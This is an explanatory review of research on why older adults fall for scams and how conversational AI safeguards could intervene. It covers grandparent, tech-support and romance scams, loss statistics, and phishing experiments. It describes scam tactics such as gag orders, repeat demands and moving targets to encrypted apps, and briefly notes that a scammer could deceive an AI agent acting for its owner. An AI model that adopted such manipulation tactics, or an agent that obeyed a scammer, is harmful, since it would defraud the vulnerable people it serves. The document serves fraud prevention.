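# Designing conversational AI safeguards around evidence on why older adults fall for scams

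## How a scam works and where an AI system can intervene

Scams against older adults now run largely over phones, computers and social media. Older adults here are people aged 60 or over, unless a study sets another limit. Americans in that group reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026). Conversational AI is software that holds a dialogue in text or speech, such as chatbots and voice assistants. AI agents can also browse, place calls or make payments. A criminal can use such a system to write to hundreds of people at once, and a bank or phone company can use one to spot the fraud or hold up the payment. A safeguard that works at one step of a scam can be useless at the next, so judging it takes some knowledge of how scams proceed.

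### A family-emergency call

In a family-emergency scam, a caller poses as a relative in trouble who needs money at once. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Two in "Grandparent Scam"*, which announced charges against two Providence men, describes one alleged case. On February 18, 2020, a man in Little Compton, Rhode Island, took a call from a woman who claimed to be his granddaughter and said she was under arrest and needed bail money. A man then came on the line, introduced himself as an attorney and said the granddaughter had crashed into a police cruiser while taking a selfie. He said bail was $9,000 in cash and a bail bondsman would come to the house for it.

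The scam begins with contact and a claimed identity. In this scheme, prosecutors alleged, the person playing the relative sometimes spoke only briefly and sounded upset or ill to disguise the voice. A voice clone (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person) may make that disguise unnecessary. The supposed arrest and the approaching bondsman create urgency. The callers then isolated victims from advice by telling them that a "gag order" barred them from discussing the case. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar "grandparent scam"* (2026) describes the same tactic in a larger indictment over calls from the Montreal area to Vermont and more than 40 other states. The gag order protects the scam because one call to the real granddaughter would expose it. The man in Little Compton ignored any such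 instruction and called the police, who were in his house when the courier arrived.

When the target does pay, the callers often call again. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Face Federal Charges in Grandparent Scams* recounts a 2024 case, also an allegation, in which a couple gave a courier $18,000 as bail for their grandson. They then got a second call saying that someone was suing the grandson for $100,000 and that they had to pay $40,000 immediately. The couple then recognised the scam and called the police in Warwick, Rhode Island.

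The scammers who make such calls divide the work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* describes call centres in the Dominican Republic that took more than $5 million from over 400 people, whose average age was 84. Four men had pleaded guilty by July 2026 to running or working for the centres. An "Opener" played the grandchild and a "Closer" followed up as the attorney. "Runners" in the United States sent unwitting rideshare drivers to collect the cash, and sometimes had them take the victim to the bank for more. The callers often rang again, sometimes two or three more times, claiming that there had been a "mix up" or that a pregnant woman had lost her baby in the crash. Scammers also select whom to call. Canadian police searching a Quebec call centre found lists of elderly Americans' ages and annual incomes on one suspect's desk,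 according to court records in the IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with "grandparent scam" indictment*.

### Stages and types

Researchers divide this sequence in different ways. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted 11,573 scam conversations from 177,989 reports to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. They divided each conversation into initial contact, engagement and termination, when the scammer tries to collect money, credentials or other assets. Claimed identity, urgency and isolation mostly belong to engagement. The scheme has no separate phase for a repeat demand, which is a drawback for protection. The couple in Rhode Island lost $18,000 but kept $40,000 because they saw through the second call. In *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the same process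 from the target's side. A fraudulent message arrives, the person assesses whether it is authentic, trust forms, and a wrong decision follows.

The other main types follow most of these steps, but in a different order or at a different pace. A caller impersonating an official or a bank warns that a security problem has put the target's savings at risk and that the money must move somewhere "safe", perhaps into a Bitcoin machine. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), an annual report by the US consumer protection agency, describes how these two kinds of impersonation increasingly overlap, with many scammers posing as more than one institution in a single scam.

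In tech-support scams, the victim calls the scammer. One older adult in the FTC report saw a computer pop-up with a number for the "Microsoft Help Desk", called it, was told of an unauthorised transaction on the account, and wired $49,500. The person reported it quickly, and the receiving bank froze the full sum. According to FDIC OIG, the inspector general's office of the US deposit insurer, a ring targeted about 2,000 elderly victims with pop-ups, emails and calls that gave out phone numbers for scam call centres in India. A filter that screens only incoming calls would miss these conversations, because the victims placed the calls.

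Romance-baiting takes weeks, whereas the bail story takes an afternoon. The scammer builds an online relationship and then steers the target into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which draws on interviews with people who worked in scam compounds, divides the scam into three stages called hook, line and sinker. Low-level workers, who make up 87% of the compound's labour, handle the first two stages and pass the victim to senior operators once the victim trusts them, much as the Opener gives way to the Closer. During the hook, the worker encourages promising targets to move to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy. This takes them away from the safeguards of the platform where they met and serves the same purpose as the gag order, but more gently. Other investment scams involve no romance. For example, older adults often tell the FTC about fake cryptocurrency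 platforms that they reached through social media.

Plenty of fraud may involve no call or chat for an AI system to examine. *Extended editorial* (Button, Karagiannopoulos and colleagues, 2025) also lists rogue tradesmen on the doorstep, postal lotteries, and financial abuse by relatives or carers.

### Exposure, susceptibility, victimisation and loss

Public discussion of fraud tends to confuse exposure, susceptibility, victimisation and the size of losses. Exposure is how often scam attempts reach a person. Susceptibility is how likely the person is to comply with an attempt that reaches them. Victimisation means that a scammer has defrauded the person, and researchers usually measure it through surveys or reports to authorities. A person's expected loss over a year is roughly the number of attempts that reach them, times the share that succeed, times the average amount lost when one succeeds.

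The differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion. Shang and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older adults are over-represented among victims of online fraud, although most of the research they reviewed was about why older adults are susceptible. Button and colleagues report that in England and Wales, middle-aged people have been the most frequent victims, while average losses rise with age.

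*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. They were older than the average person who files such a report, but the sample was not limited to older adults. Of the respondents, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had engaged and lost money. These proportions varied widely by type of scam. Among 200 people who reported a fake tax-collection demand, 3% lost money, compared with 32% of the 225 who reported a tech-support scam. Blocking all the tax demands would have prevented about six losses, while blocking the similar number of tech-support contacts would have prevented about 72.

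A filter that halves exposure to scams will not halve the number of victims if it removes only crude messages that people ignore anyway. Education may make people less susceptible without reducing the number of scam calls they receive. A cap on transfers changes neither exposure nor susceptibility, but it can limit a loss to a week's spending instead of a whole pension. Evaluations have to measure what the safeguard is supposed to change, and then check whether losses fell.

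Success rates for interventions need a comparison group. DeLiema and colleagues found that 51% of people who reported that a bank, shop or other organisation had stepped in avoided losing money, which they call promising. But in the same survey, about 57% of everyone who engaged lost nothing (30% of respondents, out of the 53% who engaged). The interventions probably came late, when people were already at the counter with the money, so the lower rate doesn't show that tellers are ineffective, and the figures don't show how many losses they prevented.

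### Sensitivity, response bias and trust calibration

A person can catch more scams simply by distrusting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates that general wariness from real discernment. Suppose every message leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion. Genuine messages scatter around one average and scams around a higher one, each in a normal (bell-shaped) curve of the same width, and the reader flags whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between them. Two observable shares are enough to calculate both. H is the share of scams that the person flags, and F is the share of genuine messages that the person flags, in other words the rate of false alarms:

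d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. Moving the cut-off shifts z(H) and z(F) by the same amount, and the subtraction in the first formula cancels that shift, so d' does not change when someone only becomes warier. A negative c means the person leans towards "scam", and a positive c means they lean towards "genuine".

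For example, a person might flag 80% of scams and 20% of genuine messages, then flag 90% of scams and 34% of genuine messages after seeing a fraud warning. For contrast, the bottom row of the table shows someone who has learned to tell scams from genuine messages.

| | Scams flagged (H) | Genuine messages flagged (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| After the warning | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
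| With better discernment | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The warning has made this person more cautious but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. An evaluation that counted only the scams caught would score the second and third rows the same. In a realistic mix of messages, with 50 scams in every 1,000, the warning leads the person to catch 45 scams instead of 40, but also to reject 323 genuine messages instead of 190. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. It may well be for a $40,000 cash withdrawal, where losing the money would be much worse than losing an afternoon to a false alarm. It isn't for everyday texts from the pharmacy, and the person will probably stop heeding the warnings.

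Research on ageing gives reasons to consider both sensitivity and bias. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* (Ebner, Pehlivanoglu and Shoenfelt, 2023) links older adults' poorer detection of deception to reduced sensitivity to deceptive cues. It also cites an experiment in which older adults were biased towards believing speakers of their own age. A general warning might offset that bias, but it would do little to improve sensitivity to deceptive cues.

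When an AI system offers its own verdict, trust calibration also matters. This is the match between how far someone relies on a source and how reliable that source is. Someone who ignores a scam detector that is nearly always right has poor calibration, and so does someone who obeys one that is wrong half the time. The second error is overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. With a fraud tool, the dangerous case is false reassurance, where the system judges a scam to be genuine and the person drops their correct doubts. Increasing people's trust in the tool will not fix this, because they would follow its mistakes as readily as its good advice. Calibration also applies to trust in callers, since the gag order works by getting the target to rely on a stranger and stop consulting people who deserve more trust.

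### Four places for an AI system

Scammers can use AI systems as tools. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) identifies six stages at which a criminal might seek information: planning, gathering intelligence on targets, falsifying identities or documents, engagement and execution, evading detection, and scaling up. Only engagement and execution involves talking to the victim. The company that runs the model may see a request for a script or a fake letterhead and can have the model decline it, but it can't see the phone call that follows. A bank may see the victim's payment but not the preparation that led to it.

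As a monitor, the system follows the call or message and must raise an alarm before the person pays. Sun and colleagues score a model by how many turns before the termination phase it first raises the alarm, with every model's threshold set to a false-positive rate of 10%. However, their conversations all come from scam reports, so a false positive in this test is an alert that comes too early in a scam. The test gives little indication of how often the same model would interrupt a real call from a grandson. A person also has to act on the alert. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read a simulated phone scam of 40 utterances in five stages, after hearing that it might be a legitimate notice from a public prosecutor's office. Two groups received AI alerts and one did not. The experiment measures, among other outcomes, participants' intention to end the call,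 which is easier to form in a study than while an angry scammer is posing as a prosecutor on the phone.

The target can also describe the call to a chatbot and ask whether it sounds right. This intervention addresses the isolation step most directly. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, people who engaged with a scammer were more likely to lose money if they discussed the offer with nobody or had nobody to discuss it with. That is a correlation, and people without a confidant were more often single, divorced or widowed, so a chatbot might not provide whatever protected the others. A chatbot also helps only those who ask, and even among respondents who engaged but lost no money, just 26% had researched the offer. Some scammers also coach their targets on how to answer a bank teller's questions, and they could do the same for a chatbot's.

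An AI agent that acts for the target doesn't have to be asked for help at the critical moment. If it answers the phone or handles payments, it could call the real grandson before any money leaves the account. But a scammer who deceives the agent might never have to persuade its owner. A more combative approach is the AI baiter, which poses as a victim to keep a scammer busy. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models the chance that the scammer moves from building trust to the hook as an S-shaped function of p, the scammer's confidence in the target, given by 1/(1 + e^(−5(p − 0.40))). The chance is about 27% when p is 0.2 and 88% when p is 0.8, so the baiter has to sound like a promising victim. The model's parameters are assumed rather than estimated from observations of real scammers. If baiting works outside the model, it should reduce other people's exposure to scams,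 because the scammer has less time to call them.

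## How often older adults are defrauded and how much they lose

Several large surveys suggest that scammers don't take money from older adults more often than from younger ones. *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion* (2014), a review by Ross, Grossmann and Schryer, found no compelling evidence that consumer fraud falls disproportionately on older adults. Many people assume that it does, and Shang and colleagues trace many such claims to news reports, including an AARP Bulletin article claiming that people over 65 made up an eighth of the US population but as many as a third of consumer fraud victims. Slower thinking or greater trust might make someone easier to deceive in a laboratory, but surveys are needed to show whether scammers defraud older people more often.

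### Victimisation by age

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, whose interviewers ask a random sample of households about crimes in the past 12 months and so don't rely on complaints to the police. In *Cybercrime victimisation among older adults*, Havers, Tripathi and colleagues (2024) analysed the 2019/20 answers of 35,069 people aged 16 and over who had used the internet in the past year. Among those aged 16 to 24, 9.1% reported a cybercrime, which here covers hacking as well as online fraud, compared with 5.2% of those aged 65 to 74 and 2.7% of those aged 75 and over. After the researchers adjusted for health, occupation, deprivation and other characteristics, the oldest group's odds of victimisation (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about a quarter of the youngest group's.

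Havers and colleagues left out people who never went online, but differences in exposure could still affect their results. Someone who emails a daughter twice a month counts as an internet user but probably meets far fewer scams than someone who shops and socialises online every day. *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* reports that older people experienced less consumer fraud overall, but were more likely than others to fall victim once the researchers held internet use and online shopping constant. If that is right, low exposure has been protecting older adults, and the protection will weaken as they do more online. The adjustment is imperfect, though, because an 80-year-old who shops online as much as a 30-year-old is unusual and may differ from other 80-year-olds in ways the researchers did not measure. Still, some field experiments with simulated phishing emails have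 also found older users more likely to click, which suggests higher susceptibility once a lure arrives.

Ross, Grossmann and Schryer could be right about victimisation even if older adults are more susceptible to each scam attempt. Susceptibility matters more for designing a safeguard, because a chatbot or call monitor typically intervenes after the scam has reached its target.

The Crime Survey also provides weak evidence that the oldest victims are more likely than the youngest to be victimised repeatedly. Of the victims aged 75 and over, 23% had been victims more than once in the year, compared with 20% of the youngest victims. The adjusted odds of repeat victimisation were about twice as high for the oldest group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.074). Repeat victims made up a smaller share of everyone aged 75 and over (0.6%) than of everyone in the youngest age group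 (1.8%).

The odds of losing money were 4.25 times as high for victims aged 75 and over as for the youngest victims, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). However, only a quarter of all victims answered the question about loss, including just 13 in the oldest group. Nine of those 13 had lost money, compared with 28 of the 78 youngest. Havers and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for other factors. On the raw counts, if one of those nine had reported no loss, the result would have missed the usual threshold for significance. The survey is strong evidence that cybercrime was less common among the oldest internet users before the pandemic, but only suggestive evidence of how badly it hurt them.

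### How many older adults, and whether the number is rising

The most widely cited estimate for the United States comes from a meta-analysis by Burnes and colleagues (2017). According to Shang and colleagues, it found that financial fraud and scams affect about one in 18 older adults each year. The estimate covers only people without cognitive impairment, and *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* notes that researchers think the rate is much higher when people with impairment are included. The meta-analysis also had no younger comparison group, so it can't resolve whether older adults are defrauded more often than younger adults.

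A single survey can give a very different rate, perhaps because researchers define fraud more broadly or ask about it differently. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* describes a telephone survey of 2,000 people over 60 in Arizona and Florida, about 14% of whom had experienced consumer fraud in the past year. Older age was linked to actually being defrauded, while factors such as remote shopping and impulsiveness were linked to being targeted.

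To measure a trend, researchers need to ask similar people the same question over many years. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, did this with the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey that recruits people from their fifties onwards. The share of participants who said they had been a victim of fraud in the past five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 (347 of 6,920) to 10.2% in 2022 (448 of 4,380). Compared with 2008, the odds of reporting fraud were about 20% higher in 2010 and 2012, 69% higher in 2020, and a little more than double in 2022.

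The rise is hard to interpret because the questionnaire did not define fraud. Some respondents may have counted only successful scams, and others any attempt, so an increase in scam calls could raise the figure even if no more people lost money. The survey also did not include the question between 2012 and 2020, so it can't show when the increase happened or how much of it was due to the pandemic. It also can't show whether older adults' position worsened relative to younger people's, because it did not cover younger people.

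### Predicting who will be defrauded

Leguizamon and colleagues also tested whether a short questionnaire, the Perceived Financial Vulnerability Scale, could identify future victims. It has six questions, none of which test memory or arithmetic. Each is scored from 1 to 3, for a total between 6 and 18. Four cover how often people feel anxious about everyday financial decisions, wish they had someone to talk to about money, feel less respected than others when making financial decisions, and have been talked into spending or donating. The other two cover worry about losing financial freedom and confidence in big decisions.

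The researchers studied people who completed the scale in 2018 and answered the fraud question in 2022, excluding those defrauded before 2018. Each additional point on the scale multiplied the odds of later fraud by 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.15). The analysis did not detect an association between later fraud and age, education or income.

That last finding is uncertain because the analysis included only 304 people, with an average age of 62, and only 19 of them reported fraud. With so few cases, it could easily miss a real effect of age. The confidence interval for the odds ratio per additional year of age ran from 0.96 to 1.07, which over ten years allows anything from a one-third fall in the odds to almost a doubling. Earlier studies do little to settle the question. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* describes one study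 of 4,661 people over 50 in which younger and better-educated people were more often victims, and another of 31,000 participants in the Health and Retirement Study in which victims had less education than others. Both studies linked fraud with depression.

Even if the scale works as well as it did in this sample, a high score is a poor forecast for any one person. Leguizamon and colleagues treated scores of 10 or more as high. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

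| | Later reported fraud | Did not report fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score (10–17) | 12 | 84 | 96 |
| Lower score (6–9) | 7 | 201 | 208 |
| Total | 19 | 285 | 304 |

The scale flagged 12 of the 19 victims, which is a sensitivity of 63% (in the screening sense of the share of real cases caught, a different quantity from d'). It correctly left 201 of the 285 others unflagged, a specificity of 71%. But non-victims outnumbered victims 15 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produced many more flags than the victims did. Bayes' rule gives the chance of fraud after a high score, with the base rate being the 6.25% of the whole sample who reported fraud:

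chance of fraud = (0.63 × 0.0625) / (0.63 × 0.0625 + 0.29 × 0.9375) ≈ 0.13

High scorers had about twice the average risk of fraud, but roughly seven in eight of them reported none. An assistant that used the scale to decide whose payments to hold would burden about seven non-victims for each future victim it covered, and would miss more than a third of the victims. It might reasonably use the score to decide who gets an extra offer of help, because a mistake there would do little harm.

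### What people report losing

Loss figures seem to be the strongest evidence that older adults are worse off. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Dividing losses by complaints gives the averages in the last column.

| Age | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,000 |
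| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,000 |

People aged 60 and over filed about a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, which is close to their share of the US population, but reported 46% of the losses. The average reported loss rises with each age band. People in their fifties reported losing about six times as much per complaint as people in their twenties, a difference that is hard to attribute to the cognitive decline of old age. It seems more likely to reflect the money people accumulate as they get older, although the types of fraud also change.

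Losses reported by people over 60 rose 59% in a year, and their complaints rose 37%. The two increases came largely from different crimes, so complaint counts alone are a poor guide to where older adults lose the most money. Phishing and spoofing complaints doubled to 48,064 and accounted for nearly half of the growth in complaints, but they involved only 1% of the money. Investment fraud produced 16,926 complaints and $3.5 billion in losses, averaging more than $200,000 each.

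The FTC collects its own reports, and its totals are smaller. People aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion in 2025, up from $600 million in 2020, according to the agency's October 2026 report to Congress, as cited in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026). The FBI and FTC totals shouldn't be added together, since a victim can report to both. The FTC's age breakdown for 2024 left out complaints made to the FBI because the two agencies record age differently.

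The FTC's 2024 breakdown is the most useful for comparing age groups because the agency adjusted it for population. Older adults were less likely than people aged 18 to 59 to report losing money to fraud, and much more likely to report a scam they had spotted and avoided. About 74% of their fraud reports involved no loss. But they were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to tech support fraud, nearly three times as likely for prize and lottery fraud, and about 40% more likely for romance scams and government impersonation. *Risk Factors and Impact of Financial Fraud on Older Adults* (DeLiema and Witt, 2022), an earlier analysis of data from the same complaint system, also found that older people who reported fraud were less likely than people aged 30 and under to have lost money, but lost hundreds of dollars more on average when they did.

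In 2024, older adults were much less likely than younger adults to report losing money to investment scams, but they lost more in total to these scams than to any other type of fraud. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that older adults' total losses to investment scams rose 42% in 2025, to $1.06 billion.

### What complaints leave out

Complaint data can show which scams are growing, how they reach people and how the money is transferred. They are much less reliable for measuring how common fraud is, because most victims never complain. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Older victims may not report fraud because they are embarrassed or, as Ebner and colleagues note, afraid of losing their independence.

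After adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimated that fraud cost older adults between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. Much of the uncertainty comes from the largest losses, because nobody knows whether victims report them at the same low rate as smaller ones. As a rough illustration, older adults reported $2.4 billion in losses for 2024, 68% of which came from losses above $100,000. If only 4.8% of losses of every size are reported to the authorities, the true total is $50 billion. If victims report all of the losses above $100,000 and 4.8% of the rest, it is about $18 billion.

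Underreporting can distort comparisons between age groups unless all victims are equally likely to report their losses. Suppose that in each of two age groups, 50 people lose $200 and 10 people lose $10,000. Younger victims report half of all their losses. Older victims report half of the large losses but only a tenth of the small ones, perhaps because they would rather forget a small humiliation. The younger group then files 30 reports with an average loss of about $1,800, and the older group files 10 with an average of $5,100. Judging by these reports, older adults appear to be defrauded less often and to lose far more each time, even though both groups had the same losses.

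Havers and colleagues suspect something similar affects the Crime Survey, with older people telling interviewers only about the more serious cases. Relatives may add to the effect. In the FTC's 2024 data, someone else filed about 16% of the reports concerning people aged 80 and over, a far larger share than for any other age group. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for that age group overall, perhaps because families are more likely to discover large losses than small ones.

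Older adults do file many reports of scams that cost them nothing, though, which suggests that a good number are willing to contact the authorities, at least when they have nothing to be ashamed of. Underreporting probably hides some of their victimisation, but it would have to be much heavier among them than among younger people to reverse the gap in the Crime Survey.

### Wealth and the size of losses

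Older adults would have larger losses even if every scam were reported, because they have more money to lose. Novak notes that baby boomers, then aged roughly 62 to 80, hold about 51% of US wealth, while millennials hold 11%. If a scammer persuades a 30-year-old with $20,000 and a 70-year-old with $300,000 to hand over a tenth of their savings, the younger victim loses $2,000 and the older one $30,000, even though neither was easier to fool. The income lists on the Quebec call-centre desk suggest that wealth also attracts scammers, so it can increase how often people are targeted as well as how much they lose.

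DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud*, propose that older adults lose more partly because scammers return to them more often. The Crime Survey result on repeat victimisation gives this explanation some support but does not establish it. Whatever the cause, a retired person has fewer working years in which to earn the money back.

Losses are also unevenly distributed. In 2024, the median loss among older adults who reported losing money was $900, while the mean was about $22,000. A small number of very large losses caused the gap, and such losses are becoming more common. *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026) reports that 6,769 older adults reported losing $100,000 or more in 2025, compared with 1,136 in 2020. The 2025 group made up 6% of older adults who reported a loss that year and accounted for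 70% of the money lost. A safeguard that stops only six-figure transfers could therefore prevent most of the reported losses, but it would do nothing for the other 94% of these victims.

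## What cognitive ageing does to scam detection

Reported losses can't show whether ageing makes people easier to deceive, because they also depend on how much money people have. Experiments provide better evidence because researchers control what each participant receives and can observe the response. They suggest that ageing does make some people easier to deceive, but the size of the effect varies greatly by person and by type of test.

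### Abilities that decline and abilities that last

Working memory, the capacity to hold a few pieces of information in mind while using them, is about a quarter smaller in healthy older adults than in healthy younger adults, according to *Synergistic effects of group-based exercise to reduce loneliness and social isolation*, a paper about older people with cancer. The paper describes ordinary cognitive decline as slow, starting in the twenties and thirties. Processing speed usually declines too, as does episodic memory, which is memory for particular events such as last Tuesday's phone call. Knowledge and judgement built on experience decline much less. In a University of Florida account of its research on online deception, the psychologist Natalie Ebner says, "Cognition alone does not explain why individuals fall for social engineering attacks."

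The bail call in Little Compton shows where each ability would matter. While the "attorney" talks, the listener needs working memory to keep the crash, the $9,000 and the approaching bondsman in mind while considering whether bail really works that way. The urgency is hardest on people who process information slowly. Episodic memory matters most when the callers ring again with a "mix up", because the listener has to remember the first version to notice that the story has changed. Knowledge can end the scam much earlier, because someone who knows that courts don't send a man to the house for cash can reject the story without remembering its details.

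This matching of abilities to stages is partly guesswork, because most of the experiments use emails or websites. They probably understate how much a phone scam burdens memory, since a listener can't go back over a call as a reader can with an email. Ebner and colleagues add that intuitive decision-making holds up fairly well in later life while systematic analysis becomes less efficient, so older adults rely more on rules of thumb. This makes them easier to deceive on average, though a rule such as "never pay a stranger who rings me" would protect them well.

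### Phishing tests at home and in the laboratory

Phishing messages pose as a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link or hand over information. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, studied 182 adults aged 18 to 90. In one of two tests, they told participants that the study was about how well people "understand themselves and others", then secretly sent them two simulated phishing emails a day for 30 days. Participants scored one point if they opened at least one of the 60 emails, another if they clicked any link and a third if they entered anything on the linked page, for a total of 0 to 3.

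The same people later took an announced test in the laboratory. They rated 40 emails, half of them phishing, on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". The researchers used these ratings to calculate each person's sensitivity (d').

Older participants did worse on both tests. In the laboratory, d' fell by 0.008 with each year of age (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.012), or about 0.4 over 50 years. A drop of 0.4 would take a person with no response bias from flagging 80% of scams and 20% of genuine messages to flagging about 74% and 26%. In the covert test, the odds of a higher (worse) score rose by about 2.7% per year of age, or nearly fourfold over 50 years, though the confidence interval for the 50-year figure is wide, from about 1.6 to 9.5 times.

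The researchers also checked participants' blood for APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and gave them a set of cognitive tests. One tested working memory by asking them to repeat strings of digits backwards. Among the 46 carriers, older people with weaker working memory did particularly badly on both phishing tests. Among the 136 non-carriers, working memory made no detectable difference to the effect of age.

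That pattern is less certain than the age effect. Of the seven cognitive abilities the researchers examined, only working memory showed the pattern, and the p-values were 0.036 and 0.042, close to the usual limit of 0.05. The carriers' average age was 42, so there can't have been many older carriers with weak working memory. The analysis also removed the part of each cognitive score that age could predict, so it compared people with others of similar age and can't show whether the ordinary decline in working memory explains why older people did worse overall. Everyone was in good health, and the over-55s had all passed a cognitive screening test.

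Scores on the two phishing tests correlated at only −0.21, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues present the laboratory test as a possible tool for clinics, but a ten-minute quiz with so weak a correlation would be very little help in predicting which of two patients will click on a fake email at home. The scoring of the covert test may partly explain the low correlation, since a person who opened one email out of curiosity and deleted it got the same score as a person who opened all 60.

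### Studies that found no deficit

Other researchers have found that older adults detect scams as well as younger ones, or better. Lee, Judges and colleagues (2021), in *Can adults discriminate between fraudulent and legitimate e-mails?*, asked 100 people aged 18 to 26 and 96 people aged 60 to 90 to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Both groups got 72% right. The older group mistook more legitimate emails for scams, so they must have caught more of the actual scams to reach the same overall accuracy. In signal detection terms, the groups differed more in response bias than in sensitivity. PsyPost's *Younger, more extroverted, and more agreeable individuals are more vulnerable* reports another phishing study in which younger people did worse.

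Gavett, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults*, ran an unannounced test, but in a university laboratory. Their 91 younger participants were mostly undergraduates, and the 102 in the older group were aged 50 to 88. Each person sat alone and visited four websites on which they had accounts. Two of the sites were fakes with visibly wrong addresses. The researchers had planned to study who would log in to the fakes, but all except 12 people did, and those 12 were all in the older group. If age made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 3,000 times.

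The difference may reflect the university setting more than age. Students had good reason to trust a computer on their own campus, whereas 47% of the older group said they had browsed differently from how they would at home, compared with 19% of the younger group. Because so few people refused, Gavett and colleagues instead analysed who reported feeling suspicious, which was 41% of the older group and 29% of the younger, a gap that could be due to chance. Suspicion was most common among older people who already knew about phishing and least common among those who didn't, which suggests that knowledge protects. But only about a dozen of the older participants lacked that knowledge, so the estimate is very imprecise. Suspicion also did little to change behaviour. Of 29 people who knew about phishing, had fallen for it before and found something suspicious about the sites, 26 still typed in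 their login details.

According to Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, earlier field experiments that secretly sent participants phishing emails consistently found older people more vulnerable, while laboratory results were mixed. *When Trust Overrides Caution* (2025), a very small covert study, fits the field results. After a tailored phishing email, 19 of 21 people aged 65 and over entered personal information, compared with 13 of 20 people aged 18 to 25. With so few people, the difference could be chance (p is about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test).

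Covert and announced tests seem to measure partly different things. An announced test removes what may be the hardest step, noticing unprompted that there is anything to judge. A covert test keeps that step but usually contains no genuine messages, so it yields no false-alarm rate or d'. It also mixes susceptibility with exposure, because someone who never reads email gets a perfect score while a retired person who reads all of it is at a disadvantage. Secrecy can't fully explain the differing age results, though, because Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found an age deficit in their announced test as well, and Gavett and colleagues found none in their unannounced one.

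The distinction matters for any AI system that monitors calls or messages, because an alert moves the user from the conditions of a covert test to those of an announced one. If older adults judge as well as younger ones once they know to look, as Lee and colleagues found, a simple prompt to stop and check could be much of the help they need. If their sensitivity is lower even when they are looking, as Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found, the system also has to point out what is wrong with the message. Researchers still use the announced format to study this kind of help, as in *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026), an experiment on training people to recognise scam emails.

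### Persuasion tactics at different ages

People of different ages may also respond to different kinds of lure. In *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*, Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues (2017) secretly sent daily phishing emails for 21 days to 100 people aged 18 to 37 and 58 people aged 62 to 89, and recorded clicks with a browser plug-in. Each email combined a topic, such as health or the law, with a persuasion tactic. Younger adults were most susceptible to scarcity (the suggestion that an offer will soon run out), and older adults to reciprocation (the feeling that one should repay a favour or gift). Appeals to authority worked on both groups. One such email told the recipient that someone in custody had named them as an emergency contact and gave them two days to follow a link, much like the opening of a family-emergency scam. Another authority email, described in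 TED's *Why we fall for phishing emails and how we can protect ourselves*, was a notice of a parking fine.

Scarcity here means a limited offer, so the finding doesn't show that older adults can withstand urgency in general. A claim that a grandchild is in jail creates a very different kind of urgency. Reciprocation may help explain why older adults report losing money to tech-support fraud so much more often than younger adults do, because the caller appears to fix the computer before asking for anything. The experiment didn't test this, however, and clicking on an email is very different from wiring $49,500.

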